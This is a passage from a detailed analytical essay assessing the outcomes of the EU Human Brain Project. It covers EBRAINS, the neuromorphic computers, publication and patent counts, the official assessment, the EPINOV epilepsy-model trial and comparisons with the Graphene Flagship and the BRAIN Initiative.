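Almost everyone who took a public position in this dispute had something to gain. The signatories worked in the field that the HBP had cut, and their fallback proposal was to move its budget into competitive grants for individual scientists, a type of funding that many of their laboratories depended on. Madelin put the number of people working in neuroscience in the tens of thousands, so the 750 signatories were at most a few per cent of them. Nobody polled the rest, or the HBP's own members, whom Markram believed to be mostly on his side.

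Some of the critics gave something up, though. Dehaene left a leading role in a flagship project and never signed the letter. The signatories who kept their pledge gave up the chance to join partnering projects, for which the planners hoped to raise about €50 million a year. These scientists may have been wrong about the HBP, but it is hard to explain their actions as simply an attempt to get money.

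The reviewers were not neutral either. The Commission had chosen the HBP, called the selection a success and then picked the project's reviewers. When the BBC asked in 2014 whether the next review would be transparent and independent, a spokesperson said the Commission would take the letter into account but had to respect data-protection rules. Outsiders therefore had no way to check the panel for conflicts of interest.

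The mediators' ties, to both the project and its critics, are easier to trace. Marquardt's centre in Jülich hosted one of the HBP's supercomputers and employed Amunts. Dayan was one of the first 154 signatories of the letter whose complaints he was helping to assess. Andreas Herz, another mediator, was one of the scientists listed in the 2010 flagship proposal. Including people from both sides may have helped the mediators reach a settlement. But the signatories had asked for reviewers who had not helped develop the project, and Herz would probably not have qualified.

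The evidence is strongest on governance, because the people with most reason to defend the project criticised it too. The HBP's advisory boards, the Commission's reviewers and a committee set up by the HBP's own board all found fault with how its leaders made decisions. The experts were only giving opinions on whether a simulated brain could work, since nobody had simulated one in biological detail, and the simulations run since then are better evidence.

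## What the project left behind

When the HBP closed in September 2023, it left an atlas of the human brain, the EBRAINS infrastructure, two computers with brain-like circuits and several simulation programs. People outside the project use at least some of these. But teams had started work on several of them before the HBP began in 2013, and the project's records rarely show how much it contributed to each one.

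### The atlas

Anatomists divide the cortex into areas by differences in the size, density and layering of its nerve cells. Katrin Amunts's group at Jülich has mapped more than 200 areas for the Julich Brain Atlas, including some deep in the brain. The group cuts donated brains into sections 20 micrometres thick, stains the cell bodies, photographs each section and assembles the images into a three-dimensional model.

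The borders between brain areas vary from person to person, so the group maps several brains and aligns them in a standard space. The finished maps give the probability that a point belongs to a particular area. If an area covered a point in seven out of ten brains, for instance, that point would get a value of 0.7. Ordinary scans of living people are far too coarse to show single cells, but researchers can use the maps to estimate which areas were active or damaged.

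HBP members added maps of nerve fibres and linked the atlas to an American database of where genes are active in the brain. In one study, researchers used the atlas to compare brain scans of 73 people with depression and 73 healthy people. The front tip of the brain has two areas that can be told apart under a microscope, and the inner one on the left side differed most between the groups.

The human atlas had about 1,500 unique users a month in 2024, according to Pipa and colleagues, who wrote the Commission's ten-year assessment. In its closing brochure, the Human Brain Project reported over 30,000 downloads of a companion atlas of the rat brain, which has 224 regions. Both numbers are respectable for specialist tools, though not everyone who downloads an atlas uses it. The most detailed part of the human atlas is BigBrain, a model of one person's brain at nearly cellular resolution, which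 Amunts and her colleagues published in June 2013, shortly before the HBP began.

### EBRAINS

The HBP opened its six platforms in 2016, but Amunts told Nature that they were "rather independent" at first. Neuroscientists had little help using data from one platform in a simulation on another. *Human Brain Project Partnering Projects Meeting* (Lorents, Colin and colleagues, 2023) describes how the members planned a joint platform in 2018 and created EBRAINS the following year, with its own legal entity. Its headquarters are in Brussels, and groups of institutions in 11 countries act as national nodes.

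A laboratory with recordings from mouse neurons can submit them to EBRAINS, where curators check that the description (species, brain region, method and so on) follows a common format. The curators then enter it in the Knowledge Graph, a searchable database that connects data sets with models, software and places in the atlases. Other researchers can find the recordings there and use them to build or test models. This directly addresses Frégnac and Laurent's complaint about the lack of a common format, at least for the laboratories that take part.

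Users who need a supercomputer can apply for free computing time on Fenix, a network of European computing centres that the HBP helped to set up. Experts review each proposal. The HBP listed 185 projects that had used Fenix by 2023. Of these, 101 were in computational neuroscience or the HBP itself, and 84 were in fields such as chemistry, materials science and astronomy.

In September 2023 EBRAINS offered 1,029 data sets, 224 tools and 250 models. The HBP counted 8,475 returning users from 1,491 institutions over the previous twelve months, and the Commission later put the number of users above 10,000. Pipa and colleagues warned that the figures might be biased because they did not separate out people who had logged in only once. The figures also did not show how many users came from outside the consortium. The HBP had more than 500 researchers and had taught about 5,500 people on its courses,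 so insiders and trainees could make up a large part of the total.

The medical platform shows how such figures can mislead. It lets hospitals analyse patient records together, but the software sends out only combined results, so no record leaves its hospital. CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 2*, the official summary of the last phase, reports that the platform was in 60 hospitals. Yet Pipa and colleagues wrote that its use "has remained limited". They thought two later platforms with narrower aims were working better, including one on which epilepsy centres share recordings from electrodes inside the brain.

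### SpiNNaker and BrainScaleS

Ordinary supercomputers typically need several minutes to simulate one second of activity in a large, detailed brain network. Learning and development take hours or days, so modellers can hardly study them this way. The HBP's neuromorphic computers were meant to run such simulations faster and use much less power.

SpiNNaker, a digital machine from the University of Manchester, divides a network of neurons among a very large number of small processors. Each processor simulates a few of the neurons and sends the other processors a tiny message whenever one of its neurons fires. The machine advances in one-millisecond steps and runs at the same speed as a real brain, so researchers can connect it to a robot that has to react in real time.

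BrainScaleS, from Heidelberg University, models neurons with analogue circuits instead of calculating their behaviour. The circuits' voltages rise and fall as a neuron's would, but about 10,000 times faster, so a day of brain activity takes less than nine seconds. Each module is a single silicon wafer holding 448 chips.

Both machines predate the HBP. SpiNNaker began with British funding and BrainScaleS with earlier EU projects. Alain Destexhe, a neuroscientist in that line of EU projects, wrote in *In Silico, Computer Simulations from Neurons up to the Whole Brain* (2021) that the line had continued "almost intact" inside the HBP. Pipa and colleagues credit the HBP mainly with the software that made the machines available to outsiders as services, and with supporting a second generation of chips for both. They also credit it with PyNN, a language in which a modeller can describe a network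 once and run it on either machine, but the paper they cite for PyNN is from 2009, before the HBP began.

Several HBP groups competed to run the same model of a small piece of cortex at the speed of a real brain. SpiNNaker succeeded first, on chips that were already old. Groups using supercomputers and graphics processors then achieved similar results on much newer hardware. SpiNNaker's success with older chips is good evidence for its design, but modellers who can get the same speed from ordinary chips have less reason to learn an unusual machine.

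The members had planned to use the machines mostly to model the brain, but they became more interested in using them for artificial intelligence as it grew into an industry over the same ten years. But AI developers mostly chose graphics processors. The Dresden company SpiNNcloud Systems now sells the second-generation SpiNNaker and has run pilot projects with BMW and Infineon. Pipa and colleagues advised the company to start moving from free trials to a business that pays for itself.

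### Simulation software

EBRAINS offers simulators for different scales. Modellers use NEURON or Arbor for cells with realistic branches, and NEST for large networks of simple cells. The Virtual Brain simulates the whole brain, region by region. Researchers can also run two together, for example by simulating one region cell by cell in NEST and the rest of the brain in The Virtual Brain. Of the four, only Arbor came out of the HBP. NEURON and NEST were already decades old, and the first papers on The Virtual Brain appeared in 2013.

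Near the end, the members put together six "showcases" to demonstrate what the tools could do in combination. In one, they used The Virtual Brain to model the brains of a mouse, a monkey and a human, both awake and under anaesthesia, imitating the drugs by changing how the receptors at the synapses behaved. Activity was more synchronised in some species than in others, and they traced this to the time signals need to cross brains of different sizes. If this holds up in recordings, it is a finding about brains that would have been hard to get without a simulator.

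Pipa and colleagues wrote that The Virtual Brain's models "currently lack the capacity to represent functionally meaningful processes such as cognition". They also noted that most researchers could not simulate the whole brain cell by cell, because few have access to large enough computers.

### Papers and patents

The HBP's final count was 3,137 publications, of which 2,252 were journal articles and 124 were theses. The other 761 were preprints, conference papers, book chapters, books and miscellaneous items. "Over 3,000 papers" is therefore a generous description, since it includes much more than journal articles.

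The count by funding phase comes to 3,120, for no stated reason:

| Phase | Publications | EU grant | Publications per €1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2013 to March 2016 | 370 | €54 million | 6.9 |
| April 2016 to March 2018 | 704 | €89 million | 7.9 |
| April 2018 to March 2020 | 837 | €88 million | 9.5 |
| April 2020 to September 2023 | 1,209 | €150 million | 8.1 |

Some sources give a lower total of "over 2,500", which is probably an older count. If the members published at a steady rate in the last phase, they passed 2,500 around the end of 2021.

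The figures in the last column are fairly similar, and the differences mean little because papers often appear years after the work. The column leaves out the extra computing grant of 2018. It also counts every paper as a result of EU money, although many authors had other grants.

Members filed 92 patent applications and reported 12 granted patents. The 12 entries listed in the official assessment cover nine inventions, because a method for treating epilepsy appears three times, for three patent offices, and a way of indexing databases appears twice. Another entry has a patent number ending in A1, the code for a published application, not a granted patent. The American patent on a test for consciousness has a number from mid-2013, a few months before the HBP began.

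The members also founded 12 companies. Pipa and colleagues thought that seven of the project's 35 most marketable results could clearly become lasting businesses, and that 15 others needed a better business model.

### The Commission's assessment

The official assessment, published on 19 September 2024, was written by Gordon Pipa, Michela Chiappalone, Hilleke Hulshoff Pol, Fiona Newell and Aureli Soria-Frisch. The first four are professors, in fields from psychology to bioengineering, and Soria-Frisch works for technology companies in Barcelona. They were appointed by the Director-General of the Commission department that had funded the HBP. Roberto Viola, who held that post when the assessment came out, wrote an admiring foreword.

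The panel worked by consensus, using the project's final report and brochures, its regular activity reports and the Commission's earlier reviews. It also interviewed people in the consortium, including Amunts, Steve Furber of SpiNNaker and Jan Bjaalie, who worked on the rat atlas. Its list of evidence includes no survey of users, no interviews with critics and no comparison with brain research that the EU had funded in other ways. All five members had taken part in the Commission's periodic reviews of the HBP, so they knew the project in more detail than a new panel would have, but they were also judging work they had helped to monitor.

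The independent experts judged the HBP very positively overall. They wrote that it had a "transformative impact" on several fields and had created "a new paradigm of digital neuroscience". They singled out the atlas, the work on epilepsy and the neuromorphic computers for praise. In EBRAINS's press release *Independent expert report*, Amunts said she was glad that the project's success was "now also being recognised from the outside".

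The press release left out the panel's criticisms. Early research on cognition produced "no major breakthroughs", mainly because the groups had made too little use of what the rest of the HBP offered. Even late in the project, the panel was often unsure how some studies, such as those on smell or personality, helped it at all. Work on brain-inspired AI was "quite fragmented", and few of its results had reached EBRAINS. The robotics platform was only partly connected to the brain models and the neuroscience, even though that connection was the reason for having it. Only eight of the 155 partners were small or medium-sized companies, although the panel noted that this is normal for large research projects.

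These criticisms make the assessment more credible than its summary. They are also more informative than the summary, because it is much easier to check whether a result is on EBRAINS than whether a paradigm is new.

### What other neuroscientists made of it

Critics outside the panel had similar complaints but judged the project more harshly. Yves Frégnac told Nature in 2023, "I don't see the brain; I see bits of the brain." Fred Wolf, a theorist at Göttingen who left after signing the open letter, said he would have expected a ten-year project to produce a conceptual breakthrough. David Hansel, a neuroscientist in Paris who was never a member, blamed the goal, saying the HBP had no list of important and reasonable questions. "Basically, the 'goal' was to understand the brain," he said.

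In *Flagship Afterthoughts*, Frégnac praised the atlases and simulations but found the results disappointing for the money, because the main ideas in brain science and neuromorphic computing were largely the same as before. He said he had not used the platforms himself, so his complaint about the science is not much evidence about the tools.

Defenders of the HBP mostly point to its tools and the community it built. Amunts described the disconnected early platforms as part of a learning process and hoped EBRAINS would be a foundation for European neuroscience. John Ngai of the American BRAIN Initiative thought the move to EBRAINS had produced a valuable tool with a scale and services that similar platforms lacked. Timothy O'Leary, who had mocked the original goal, said the communities the HBP created were "an enduring legacy", though he did not want another project like the HBP in its early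 years.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Nobody on either side names a new general theory of how the brain works that came out of the HBP. Amunts, Furber and about 100 other researchers admit in *The coming decade of digital brain research* (2024) that neuroscientists still lack important insights into how the brain's structure relates to its activity and to behaviour. The two sides disagree about whether good tools were a good enough result for ten years of work, which depends partly on whether one thinks a breakthrough can be planned.

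### Who pays for EBRAINS

If scientists need EBRAINS, somebody should be willing to keep paying for it. In March 2023, six months before the HBP's funding ended, the Commission turned down an application for €38 million. Frégnac thought the managers had repeated an old mistake by asking for several dozen administrators, though he did not say that this was why the application failed. The Commission reopened the call in June after negotiating with the HBP, and a second application won EBRAINS €38 million for 2024 to 2026.

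That is nearly €13 million a year, less than a third of what the HBP received each year in its last phase, although the earlier money also paid for research. According to CORDIS's *EBRAINS 2.0*, a progress report to June 2025, the new funding has paid for larger atlases, 12 ready-to-run models, an AI service that analyses images of brain tissue and over 100 user guides. The report doesn't give the number of users, but it mentions a new "Open Metrics Framework", so better figures may follow.

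The next funding round was for €32 million. The European Research Executive Agency's *RIs services to support health research* set a deadline of 16 June 2026 and scheduled the results for October. No result seems to have been made public by early December. The agency planned to sign the grant in February 2027, after the current one ends, so EBRAINS may have to cover its own costs in between unless the Commission backdates the funding, as it did for the HBP in 2016.

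A grant from this call would be weak evidence of demand. The call had a single topic, and its official text on CORDIS, *Implementing digital services to empower neuroscience research for health*, sets the task of operating EBRAINS and attracting "a wide community of users, including industrial users". The Commission had largely decided by then to keep supporting EBRAINS. The 2023 refusal is better evidence because it shows that funding was not automatic, but the Commission changed its mind within months.

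EBRAINS also has a €1.4 million grant to recruit more national nodes and users from June 2026 to November 2027. In 2026 it became an associate partner in the European Partnership for Brain Health, which plans to spend about €500 million over ten years. That status normally brings no EU funding.

Lorents and colleagues wrote in 2023 that the national nodes were meant to help EBRAINS move from EU to national funding. Three years later, the Commission is still the main visible source of money. Money from national governments and paying companies would be a better sign that people need the service, because these funders have less reason than the Commission to protect a flagship's reputation.

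### The promises, scored

The table scores the ten main claims that the founders and the Commission made between 2009 and 2013. "Changed" means the members replaced the promised thing with something related.

| Claim | Score | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed, realistic model of the human brain by 2019 | Dropped | Infrastructure replaced it as the main goal after 2015 |
| Technology to simulate the brain down to molecules | Partly met | Simulators exist for each scale from molecules to the whole brain, and some work together |
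| First simulations of a human brain by about 2020 | Changed | The members simulated whole brains region by region, not cell by cell |
| Working model accurate down to molecules | Dropped | Nobody has one |
| Exascale supercomputer | Changed | Others built the machines, and the HBP organised access to existing computers |
| Platforms open to outside users by March 2016 | Met | They opened in 2016, as six separate systems |
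| Drug simulation and far fewer animal experiments | Changed | Members modelled drug molecules and applied for patents, but the official assessment reports no fall in animal experiments |
| Personalised treatment of brain disease | Partly met | A trial of personal brain models in epilepsy surgery began in 2019 |
| Genuinely intelligent robots | Dropped | Members built robots for narrow tasks |
| Systems with brain-like intelligence | Partly met | The neuromorphic machines work and are open to users, but are not intelligent |

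Only one of the ten claims was fully met. The three that the members dropped were among the most striking. A stricter reader could mark the last claim as dropped, and a more generous one could count the region-by-region models as the promised first simulations, because Markram did not always specify how detailed those would be.

Project members came fairly close to the 2010 proposal's more modest first step for robots, a detailed brain model that could find its way around. They gave robots simulated versions of the hippocampus and the cerebellum, which helps control movement, and taught robots to remember places. Some of the models were probably too abstract to count as "biologically detailed".

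The early documents leave open whether the scientists who joined the project believed in the promise that made it famous, a simulation of the human brain. Frégnac, who was there, wrote that most participants were convinced from the start that nobody would simulate a fully digitised human brain in ten years, though he was writing a decade later and as a critic.

The HBP did much better against the targets it set later. The seven objectives of its last phase included establishing EBRAINS, providing a multilevel atlas and "increas[ing] capacity" for modelling. It achieved the first two, and the third would have been hard to fail. The managers also tracked 15 numerical indicators, and the project exceeded its targets on nine of them, mostly those for the number of institutions using or contributing to EBRAINS. A project that can rewrite its goals halfway will usually meet the final version. The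 rewriting was sensible, and the mediators had asked for it, but it means the final scores show how well the members carried out the revised plan, not whether the EU got what it set out to buy in 2013.

### Value for money

Dividing the EU's €406 million by 3,137 publications gives about €129,000 each, but this figure is nearly useless because it counts an unread paper the same as the BigBrain. It also relies on the assumption that the researchers would have published nothing without the HBP, although many were established scientists who would have published with other grants. The neuromorphic teams, for example, had already been working together for years.

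Evaluations by a funder have a different weakness. A finding of poor value would have reflected badly on the Commission's decisions, including the one to keep paying for EBRAINS. There is no sign that the Commission told the panel what to write, and the panel did criticise the project. But the panel's task was to judge the HBP against the objectives of the project and the flagship scheme, and it was not required to consider what else the money could have done.

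A better study would start from that question, and could compare the HBP with the 2014 protesters' fallback, grants from the European Research Council. These are typically around €2 million, so €406 million would have paid for about 200 of them. Evaluators could pick neuroscience grants from the same years worth the same total, mix their best results with the HBP's, and ask neuroscientists from outside Europe to rate them without knowing who had paid. The raters would recognise some of the work, so the test would not be fully blind. It would also be unfair to the HBP if it covered only papers, because much of the money went into tools.

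The useful evidence about the tools is how outsiders use them, but Pipa and colleagues did not even have the number of outside users. EBRAINS could publish how many people with no HBP funding came back a year after their first visit, and what they used. Evaluators could then ask a sample of them what they would have done without it. Some would say they would have lost years of work, and others that they would have downloaded NEST from somewhere else. Frégnac points out that the HBP had no common evaluation grid throughout the project, because its objectives kept changing and the Commission kept replacing its reviewers. If the Commission had fixed a few such measures in 2013, it would now have ten years of data.

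## Clinical tests of the project's brain models

One branch of the HBP's modelling has reached a randomised trial in epilepsy surgery. This is a stricter test of a brain model than user counts or expert reviews, because after the operation the patient either keeps having seizures or stops. The model, called the Virtual Epileptic Patient, is a personalised version of The Virtual Brain, the region-by-region simulator that EBRAINS hosts. Viktor Jirsa, who directs a neuroscience institute in Marseille, led the work, which was meant to help surgeons find where a patient's seizures start. The investigators do not appear to have published outcome figures by early December 2026, so there is no evidence yet that the model helps patients.

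### How the model works

About a third of people with epilepsy keep having seizures despite drugs. Surgeons can cure some of them by removing the tissue where the seizures begin, known as the epileptogenic zone, but only about half of these operations succeed, a rate that has hardly changed in decades. In MedicalExpo e-Magazine's *Neuroscience*, Jirsa said most failures happen because doctors have not found all the tissue responsible. In difficult cases, doctors put thin electrodes into the brain and wait for a seizure, but they use as few as they can and so cannot record everywhere.

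Jirsa's team combines the electrode recordings with scans of the same patient. Software uses an ordinary MRI scan to divide the brain into 162 regions, and a nerve-fibre scan, like the one the Fudan team used, to estimate how strongly the regions are connected. The team models each region with the same equations, called the Epileptor, which can produce seizure-like activity. The most important number in them is the region's excitability. An unconnected region's simulated activity settles down when excitability is below about −2.06 and starts to oscillate, as in a seizure, just above that. In the full model, this threshold also depends on the region's connections.

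The software then tries many combinations of excitability values, calculates what the electrodes would have recorded for each, and favours those that best match the real recordings. It gives every region a score and flags those above 0.5. Doctors receive a list of the flagged regions and a scan that shows them in red. They can also try "virtual surgery" by removing regions from the model and simulating the seizure again.

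Wang, Woodman and others on Jirsa's team report in *Virtual Epileptic Patient (VEP)*, a 2022 preprint, that different model settings can produce different activity in the brain but similar signals at the electrodes. Modellers of lobster circuits had a similar problem, finding that very different settings could produce the same rhythm. Jirsa's team narrows the possibilities by starting from a guess, which can come from the recordings, a visible lesion or the doctors' opinion. If the guess comes from the doctors, the model's agreement with them is weaker evidence that the model is right.

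This is very far from the bottom-up simulation Markram promised. Each region of the model covers about 16 square centimetres of cortex, which must contain something like 100 million neurons, and represents all of them with one small set of equations. The Epileptor's designers chose its equations because they reproduce the course of a seizure, and the equations don't represent cells, synapses or ion channels. The team has a finer version with 260,000 points, each covering about a square millimetre, but used the coarse one to estimate where seizures start because it needs much less computing. Jirsa told MedicalExpo that nobody can build an exact model of the brain today, and that modellers don't need every detail to understand how it works on a large scale.

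### The 53 earlier patients

The team first tried the model on 53 patients whose electrode recordings it already had. *Virtual epileptic patient brain modeling* (Makhalova, Medina Villalon and colleagues, 2022) compared the regions the model flagged with those that two expert clinicians had identified from the same recordings with the help of a standard signal index. On average, 64% of the regions the model flagged were also on the clinicians' list, but it flagged only 44% of the clinicians' regions. Wang and colleagues, who also studied 53 patients, probably the same ones, reported 61% and 48%.

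These figures measure agreement with doctors, who are often wrong about where seizures start. Surgical outcomes are a better check. If a patient becomes seizure-free, the surgeons must have removed enough of the right tissue, so a flagged region they left in place was probably a false alarm. If the seizures continue, a flagged region left in place may be the reason.

Wang and colleagues had post-surgery scans for 25 patients. Surgeons had left in place an average of 2.8% of the regions the model flagged in the 12 patients who became seizure-free, and 40.7% in the 13 who did not. In the seizure-free group, the model's false-alarm rate was lower than the standard index's 14.9%.

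These results are encouraging, but they have other possible explanations. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that surgeons had removed large areas in some patients, which made false alarms less likely. In one seizure-free patient, the model had flagged three regions and the surgeons had removed 19. The clinicians' own list also distinguished seizure-free patients from the others. Makhalova and colleagues found that surgeons had left 8% of the clinicians' regions in place in seizure-free patients and 33% in the others, compared with 9% and 45% of the model's regions. Some patients may have had more widespread epilepsy, which would have made it harder to remove every region on either list.

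The model also missed some regions that probably mattered. In four of the seizure-free patients, it flagged a smaller area than the surgeons had removed, and every region it missed contained a lesion visible on a scan. Makhalova and colleagues say the surgeons might not have needed to remove these regions, or the model might not have been sensitive enough. A study of past operations can't show which is right, because nobody can repeat the operation with a smaller cut.

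One patient, a 29-year-old woman, had two operations. The model flagged three regions of her brain, and surgeons first removed the two that her doctors had also identified. Her seizures returned within weeks. Jirsa told Physics World (*Virtual brain helps improve the outcome of epilepsy surgery*) that surgeons had since removed the third region and that she had been free of seizures for the five months after that. But Makhalova and colleagues, describing what appears to be the same woman, report that the second operation was also meant to remove other tissue that the model had not flagged. Doctors also normally wait a year before calling an operation a success.

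Researchers can test the software on simulated patients, for whom they know exactly where the seizures start. Wang and colleagues used the finer version of the model to simulate a seizure that began in three regions, and the coarse version found all three. *Virtual epilepsy patient cohort* (Dollomaja, Wang and colleagues, 2025) later presented 30 such patients, generated from the data of real ones. These tests can show that the software recovers the right answer when seizures behave as the equations assume, but they can't show that real seizures behave that way.

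### The EPINOV trial

In a randomised trial, chance decides which patients' doctors see the model's results, so the two groups should otherwise be similar. The French trial, EPINOV, enrolled its first patient in June 2019 and planned to include 356 at 11 epilepsy centres. According to the trial's registry entry, Assistance Publique Hopitaux de Marseille's *Improving EPilepsy Surgery Management and progNOsis Using Virtual Epileptic Patient Software (VEP)* (2018), patients had to be aged 12 to 65 and in hospital for electrode recordings. In one group, the doctors who met to plan treatment received the model's report and could take it into account, while in the other they planned treatment as usual. The main outcome is whether the patient is free of seizures, without disabling side effects, a year later.

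The trial is open label, so everyone knows which group each patient is in. This was hard to avoid, because doctors can't use a report without knowing they have it. Whether a patient has had a seizure in the past year is fairly objective, but whether a side effect is disabling is a clinical judgement, and a doctor who believes in the model might be more lenient. The investigators also planned to run the model afterwards on patients from the comparison group who had surgery, which would give a larger version of the earlier study.

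The results are years late. Fondation pour la Recherche Médicale's *Grâce à votre impôt, encouragez la recherche médicale d’excellence*, a French charity's article written with Jirsa's help, said that the first surgical results were due from 2022. The registry later gave December 2025 as the expected end of the study. On 9 December 2025 Jirsa presented what EBRAINS's *EPINOV Clinical Trial* called "first insights" at a public meeting that he also moderated. EBRAINS's summary gives no success rates for either group. It says the evaluation phase should end by late 2026, after which the team in Marseille will analyse the data.

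The summary describes two patients. For one of them, the model indicated that surgeons could have stopped the seizures by removing less tissue. Nobody performed that smaller operation, so the prediction gives little evidence of whether the model is right. The published information also does not support EBRAINS's claim that the preliminary results showed neurotechnology "beginning to transform epilepsy care".

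Outside specialists are still cautious. In a September 2026 review, *Multimodal neuroimaging fusion in presurgical evaluation of drug-resistant epilepsy*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues call the Virtual Epileptic Patient and similar models "largely investigational" and warn that doctors can become more confident about where seizures start without curing more patients. On 3 December 2026, *The AI revolution reaching inside the brain*, an article in the EU's own research magazine, Horizon Magazine, described testing an operation on a virtual brain as a future that Jirsa "is working towards".

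### How large a benefit the trial could detect

Suppose that half of the 356 patients were in each group, and that half of those treated without the model became seizure-free. Researchers usually accept a 5% risk of a false positive and want an 80% chance (called 80% power) of detecting a real effect. By these standards, the smallest difference the trial could reliably detect is roughly

2.8 × √(2 × 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 178) ≈ 0.15,

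or 15 percentage points. (The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, for the 5% risk, and 0.84, for the 80% power.) The model would have to raise the success rate from 50% to about 65%, which would be a huge improvement in a field that has made little progress in 50 years. To detect an improvement of five points, the investigators would need about 1,570 patients in each group.

The calculation also assumes that every patient had an operation. Patients joined the trial at the recording stage, and many people who have recordings never have surgery. In the earlier cohort, 28 of the 53 patients had surgery. Of the other 25, 13 had seizures that started on both sides of the brain or in several places, and seven faced a high risk of losing an important function. Four had already become seizure-free after the recording or a small heat treatment through the electrodes, and one refused surgery. If the same share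 had surgery in EPINOV, about 94 patients in each group would have had an operation.

| Patients compared | Number in each group | Success without the model | Success needed with the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 356, if everyone had surgery | 178 | 50% | 65% |
| Only those who had surgery | 94 | 50% | 70% |
| All 356, counting those without surgery as failures | 178 | 26% | 40% |

In the last row, 76% of the operations planned with the model would have to succeed. The middle row looks easier but is less reliable, because the model could affect who has surgery. If it flagged regions all over a patient's brain, the doctors might decide not to operate. The patients in that group who still had surgery would then be easier cases, and their results would look better even if the model had not improved any operations. Sparing a patient a pointless operation would be a benefit, but it would not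 count as a success under the main outcome.

The model can also help only if it changes what doctors do. In 40 of the 53 patients in the earlier cohort, it flagged at least one region that the clinicians had not identified, so its results often differed from theirs. One of the most useful things the investigators could publish is how often doctors in the trial acted on the model's reports. If EPINOV finds no significant difference, the model could still have a small benefit, but it would be hard to argue for a large one unless few patients had surgery or doctors mostly ignored the reports.

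### What the HBP contributed

The HBP helped pay for the study of the 53 earlier patients, and Jirsa told Physics World that his team had developed its methods for personalising brain networks within the project. But he had led The Virtual Brain since 2005, according to EBRAINS's *Epinov trial*, and the French state paid for the clinical trial. Institut de Neurosciences des Systèmes' *Closing ceremony of RHU EPINOV project* (2023) gives its budget as €5.3 million over six years, about 1% of what the EU spent on the HBP. The model would probably have existed without the HBP, but it might have taken longer to reach patients.

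The software is not yet in use outside research. VB-Tech, a company set up to sell it, planned in its 2021 slides to bring it to market in 2025 or 2026. By December 2025 the company's chief executive, Jean-Marc Ferrier, was saying that the commercial version would need further clinical studies before hospitals could use it.

The HBP also lists a measure of consciousness, a visual implant and a treatment for paralysis among its medical results. None of the three needed a simulated human brain, and the ideas behind them are older than the project.

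Marcello Massimini's group in Milan measures consciousness by sending a magnetic pulse through the skull, recording the brain's electrical response and calculating how far a computer can compress the recording. The response is usually more complex, and so harder to compress, in a conscious person than in someone under anaesthesia. In 2016 the group reported a cutoff that correctly classified all 150 people in a reference group. Nine of 43 patients whom doctors had diagnosed as vegetative also scored above it. These nine may have been conscious, but they could not communicate, and nobody had another way to check. The group had published the method in August 2013, two months before the HBP began, so only its later work can count as a result of the project.

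For the visual implant, Pieter Roelfsema's group in Amsterdam put about 1,000 electrodes into the visual cortex of monkeys. In 2020 the group reported that stimulating several electrodes at once made the monkeys see patterns of dots, which they recognised as letters. The monkeys had normal sight, so the study did not show that the implant would work in blind people. The group also had other funders, and the HBP's leaders had tried to drop monkey experiments in 2014.

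Grégoire Courtine and Jocelyne Bloch in Lausanne developed the treatment for paralysis, which stimulates the spinal cord with implanted electrodes. In 2022 they reported that three men with completely paralysed legs could stand and take steps, with some of their weight supported, within a day of starting the stimulation. Their team used personalised computer models of the spinal cord to decide where to put the electrodes, so this is the closest of the three to the HBP's way of working. The study had no comparison group. Courtine's laboratory had already used spinal stimulation to help paralysed rats walk in 2012, so the work would very likely have gone ahead without the HBP.

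## How other large projects fared

Comparing the HBP with other large projects is the closest available test of what caused its trouble. The obvious possible causes are the size of its promise, the way its leaders ran it, the state of neuroscience, and large-scale funding itself. If any one of these was enough to cause a crisis, other projects that shared it should have had one too.

### The other flagship

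The Graphene Flagship is the closest match to the HBP. It won the same competition on the same day, with the same planned budget of €1 billion and the same funding rules. The Commission invested €401 million directly in graphene, according to the Graphene Flagship, and €406 million in the HBP.

The graphene team wanted to bring graphene and similar materials to the point where they could "revolutionise multiple industries" and to put Europe at the centre of the change. The Graphene Flagship (2024) lists more than 200 partners, 20 spin-off companies and over 100 products among the results. In Science|Business' *Graphene start-ups contemplate life after the €1B flagship* (2023), the flagship's director, Jari Kinaret, counted 83 patents and well over 5,000 publications. The HBP's members reported 3,137 publications, 92 patent applications and 12 companies. The graphene project is ahead on most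 of these counts, but by less than the two projects' reputations suggest.

The claims about economic benefits are weaker. The Graphene Flagship commissioned an estimate from WifOR, a research institute, which credited it with €5.8 billion of added value and 81,622 jobs. The flagship's managers described this as 14.5 times what the Commission had invested. But WifOR based its estimate on a total investment of €1.4 billion, and the added value is only about four times that. The flagship also published WifOR's figures for the 27 EU countries alone, €3.8 billion and 38,400 jobs between 2014 and 2030, so part of the benefit was a forecast.

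None of this amounts to a revolution in several industries, and Chemistry World's *A decade on how has the EU’s €1 billion gamble* concluded that there was "still a long way to go". Yet graphene researchers organised no protest like the neuroscientists' open letter. The Graphene Flagship (2017) reported that, in the first year after the ramp-up phase, the Commission's reviewers found the project had met most of its objectives. A grand goal and a €1 billion flagship were therefore not enough to cause a crisis.

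Governance may explain part of the difference. Kinaret directed the flagship from Chalmers University of Technology in Gothenburg, while Andrea Ferrari, at Cambridge, was responsible for science and technology. It probably mattered more that the flagship was not identified with any single research programme. Members worked on batteries, solar panels, brain implants and de-icing systems for aircraft, and if one of these failed, the others could continue. The HBP had 13 subprojects, but the public knew it for one simulation, and the scientist who had planned that simulation sat on the committee that ran the whole project.

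Graphene researchers also had an easier subject. Physicists had isolated the material in 2004, and a company could find out fairly quickly whether it made a better battery. The comparison can't separate the effect of this advantage from that of better governance. After the first ten years the Commission spread the work more widely still, and the initiative now consists of 13 research projects and one coordinating project.

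### Many grants instead of one consortium

The American BRAIN Initiative was as tool-driven as the HBP. President Obama announced it in April 2013, six months before the HBP began, as an effort to develop technologies for studying the brain in action. A working group led by the neuroscientists Cornelia Bargmann and William Newsome planned for researchers to mostly develop and test tools until 2020, then use them to make discoveries until 2025.

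The main difference was who chose the work. Ten institutes of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) run the initiative's largest part. Scientists answer published calls with their own proposals, and other scientists review every application. NIH staff then choose among the high-scoring applications according to the programme's priorities, as the NIH BRAIN Initiative's *Understanding the BRAIN Initiative Budget* explains. A laboratory that loses one competition can enter the next, whereas the HBP's leaders removed 18 laboratories from the core project when they dropped one subproject.

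In 2023, teams with BRAIN Initiative grants published an atlas of the whole mouse brain that sorted its cells into about 5,300 types. The initiative also helped pay for tracing the wiring of the fruit fly's brain, which the most accurate simulation so far depends on. These are definite products, but the initiative as a whole has no endpoint that could be checked, because its official aim is to understand how the brain works, and nobody expects to finish that.

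Congress gave the NIH programme $680 million in 2023 alone, more than the EU gave the HBP in ten years. Neuroscientists evidently don't object to spending a lot on tools when many of them can compete for the money.

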